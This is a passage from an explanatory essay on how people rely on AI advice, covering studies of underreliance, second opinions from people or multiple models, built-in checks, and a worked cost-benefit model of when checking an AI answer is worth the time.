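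People who have already chosen an answer also tend to stick to it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on topics such as skin lesions, fake videos and hotel reviews. When a person's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, an AUC of 0.57. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so underreliance was the bigger problem. In every 100 cases, people rejected about 14 right answers that would have corrected them and accepted about 3 wrong ones.

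Bo and colleagues also had all participants answer before seeing the model's advice. On the law school logic questions, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1% after they saw it. It would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

Berger and colleagues recommend having the person and the AI answer independently, with a second person deciding when they disagree. In their data, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's answer as advice. However, it required the second person in 22% to 49% of cases and did worse than advice when the AI was wrong.

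Consulting a second model costs less than consulting a second person, but adding more models does not always improve accuracy. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people received advice from one, three or five AI advisors while predicting from a profile whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would want another date. Three advisors improved accuracy over one on income (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and on dating, but not significantly on reoffending. Five brought no further gain.

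Agreement among the advisors was persuasive even when they were wrong. On the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisors were wrong, and 60% of the time when one of the three agreed with them. The advisors were simple decision trees that the researchers chose partly because their predictions differed. Chat models trained on the same web pages may make the same mistakes, and a second assistant that also gave Northfield's rule would only make the tenant surer of it.

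Letting users decide when to see a second opinion may help. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who asked for second opinions relied less on wrong AI advice without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. People took longer to decide with second opinions in the first two experiments, but not in the third, where second opinions appeared only on request.

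A built-in test gives the user a result instead of another opinion. For example, a coding assistant can run its program on examples with known answers. For the tenant, software could compare the city in the question with the city on the cited page, which would catch the Northfield error but not an outdated rule. The test also has to be easy to use. *AI Watchdog* summarises five earlier studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. Even an easy test helps only people who use it, as with the optional button in Mengqi Liao and Sundar's experiment.

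### When a check is worth its cost

Having to check every answer can make a model not worth asking. This depends on how long the check takes, how likely the answer is to be right and how serious an error would be.

Suppose that finding the notice period without AI takes the tenant 30 minutes, so a right answer saves 30 minutes. Opening the official page and comparing the number takes 5 minutes and always shows whether the answer is right. If it is wrong, the tenant does the full search after all. Acting on a wrong answer costs H minutes of trouble. With r as the chance that the answer is right, the average savings are

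act without checking: 30r − H(1 − r)  check first: 30r − 5  don't use the answer: 0.

Checking is the best of the three when

5/30 < r < 1 − 5/H.

If an error wastes 270 minutes, checking is worthwhile when the answer has between a 17% and 98% chance of being right. If an error wastes only 30 minutes, the range is 17% to 83%. Below the range, the tenant should go straight to the full search, and above it they should act on the answer without checking it. If the check took 30 minutes, the range would vanish and the objection would be correct. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best rule has a similar form when a system can accept an answer, reject it or run a thorough check. Two cut-offs on an easily obtained score mark the middle range in which the thorough check is worthwhile.

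A cue can save some of this work. The next table uses the earlier badge. Out of 100 answers, the badge marks 78 as "high", of which 72 are right, and 22 as "low", of which 8 are right.

| What the user does with 100 answers | Minutes saved if an error costs 30 | Minutes saved if an error costs 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on all of them | 1,800 | −3,000 |
| Checks all of them | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Checks only those marked "low" | 2,110 | 670 |

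When errors have minor consequences, users do best to check only the answers that the badge doesn't mark "high", because "high" answers are right 92% of the time, which is above the 83% cut-off for skipping a check. When errors have serious consequences, the cut-off is 98%, so users should check the "high" answers too. Even then, checking every answer saves an average of 19 minutes per answer, because a check is much quicker than a full search.

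Real checks miss some errors. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that a check passes all of them along with one in ten of the wrong ones. Of the 82 answers that pass, 2 are wrong, so an answer that passes is right 97.6% of the time. A user who needs 99% certainty still cannot act on it, so the check doesn't change what they do and has no value to them. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) makes the same argument about AI agents that act on stored information. As the stakes rise, checking can become more worthwhile and then suddenly pointless, at which stage the agent should skip the check and decline to act. A tenant in that position would do better to ask a housing adviser than to check the page again.

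Extra effort does not easily solve this, because each further minute of checking tends to catch fewer errors than the last. In an example from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a checker whose skill is set at 1 catches two thirds of errors with one unit of effort and four fifths with two.

Checking also gives users feedback that ordinary use lacks, a benefit not counted in the arithmetic so far. A user who checks only "low" answers never finds out how often "high" ones are wrong. Checking 20 randomly chosen "high" answers would take 100 minutes and give about a four in five chance of finding at least one error. What the user learns may hold only until the developer changes the model.
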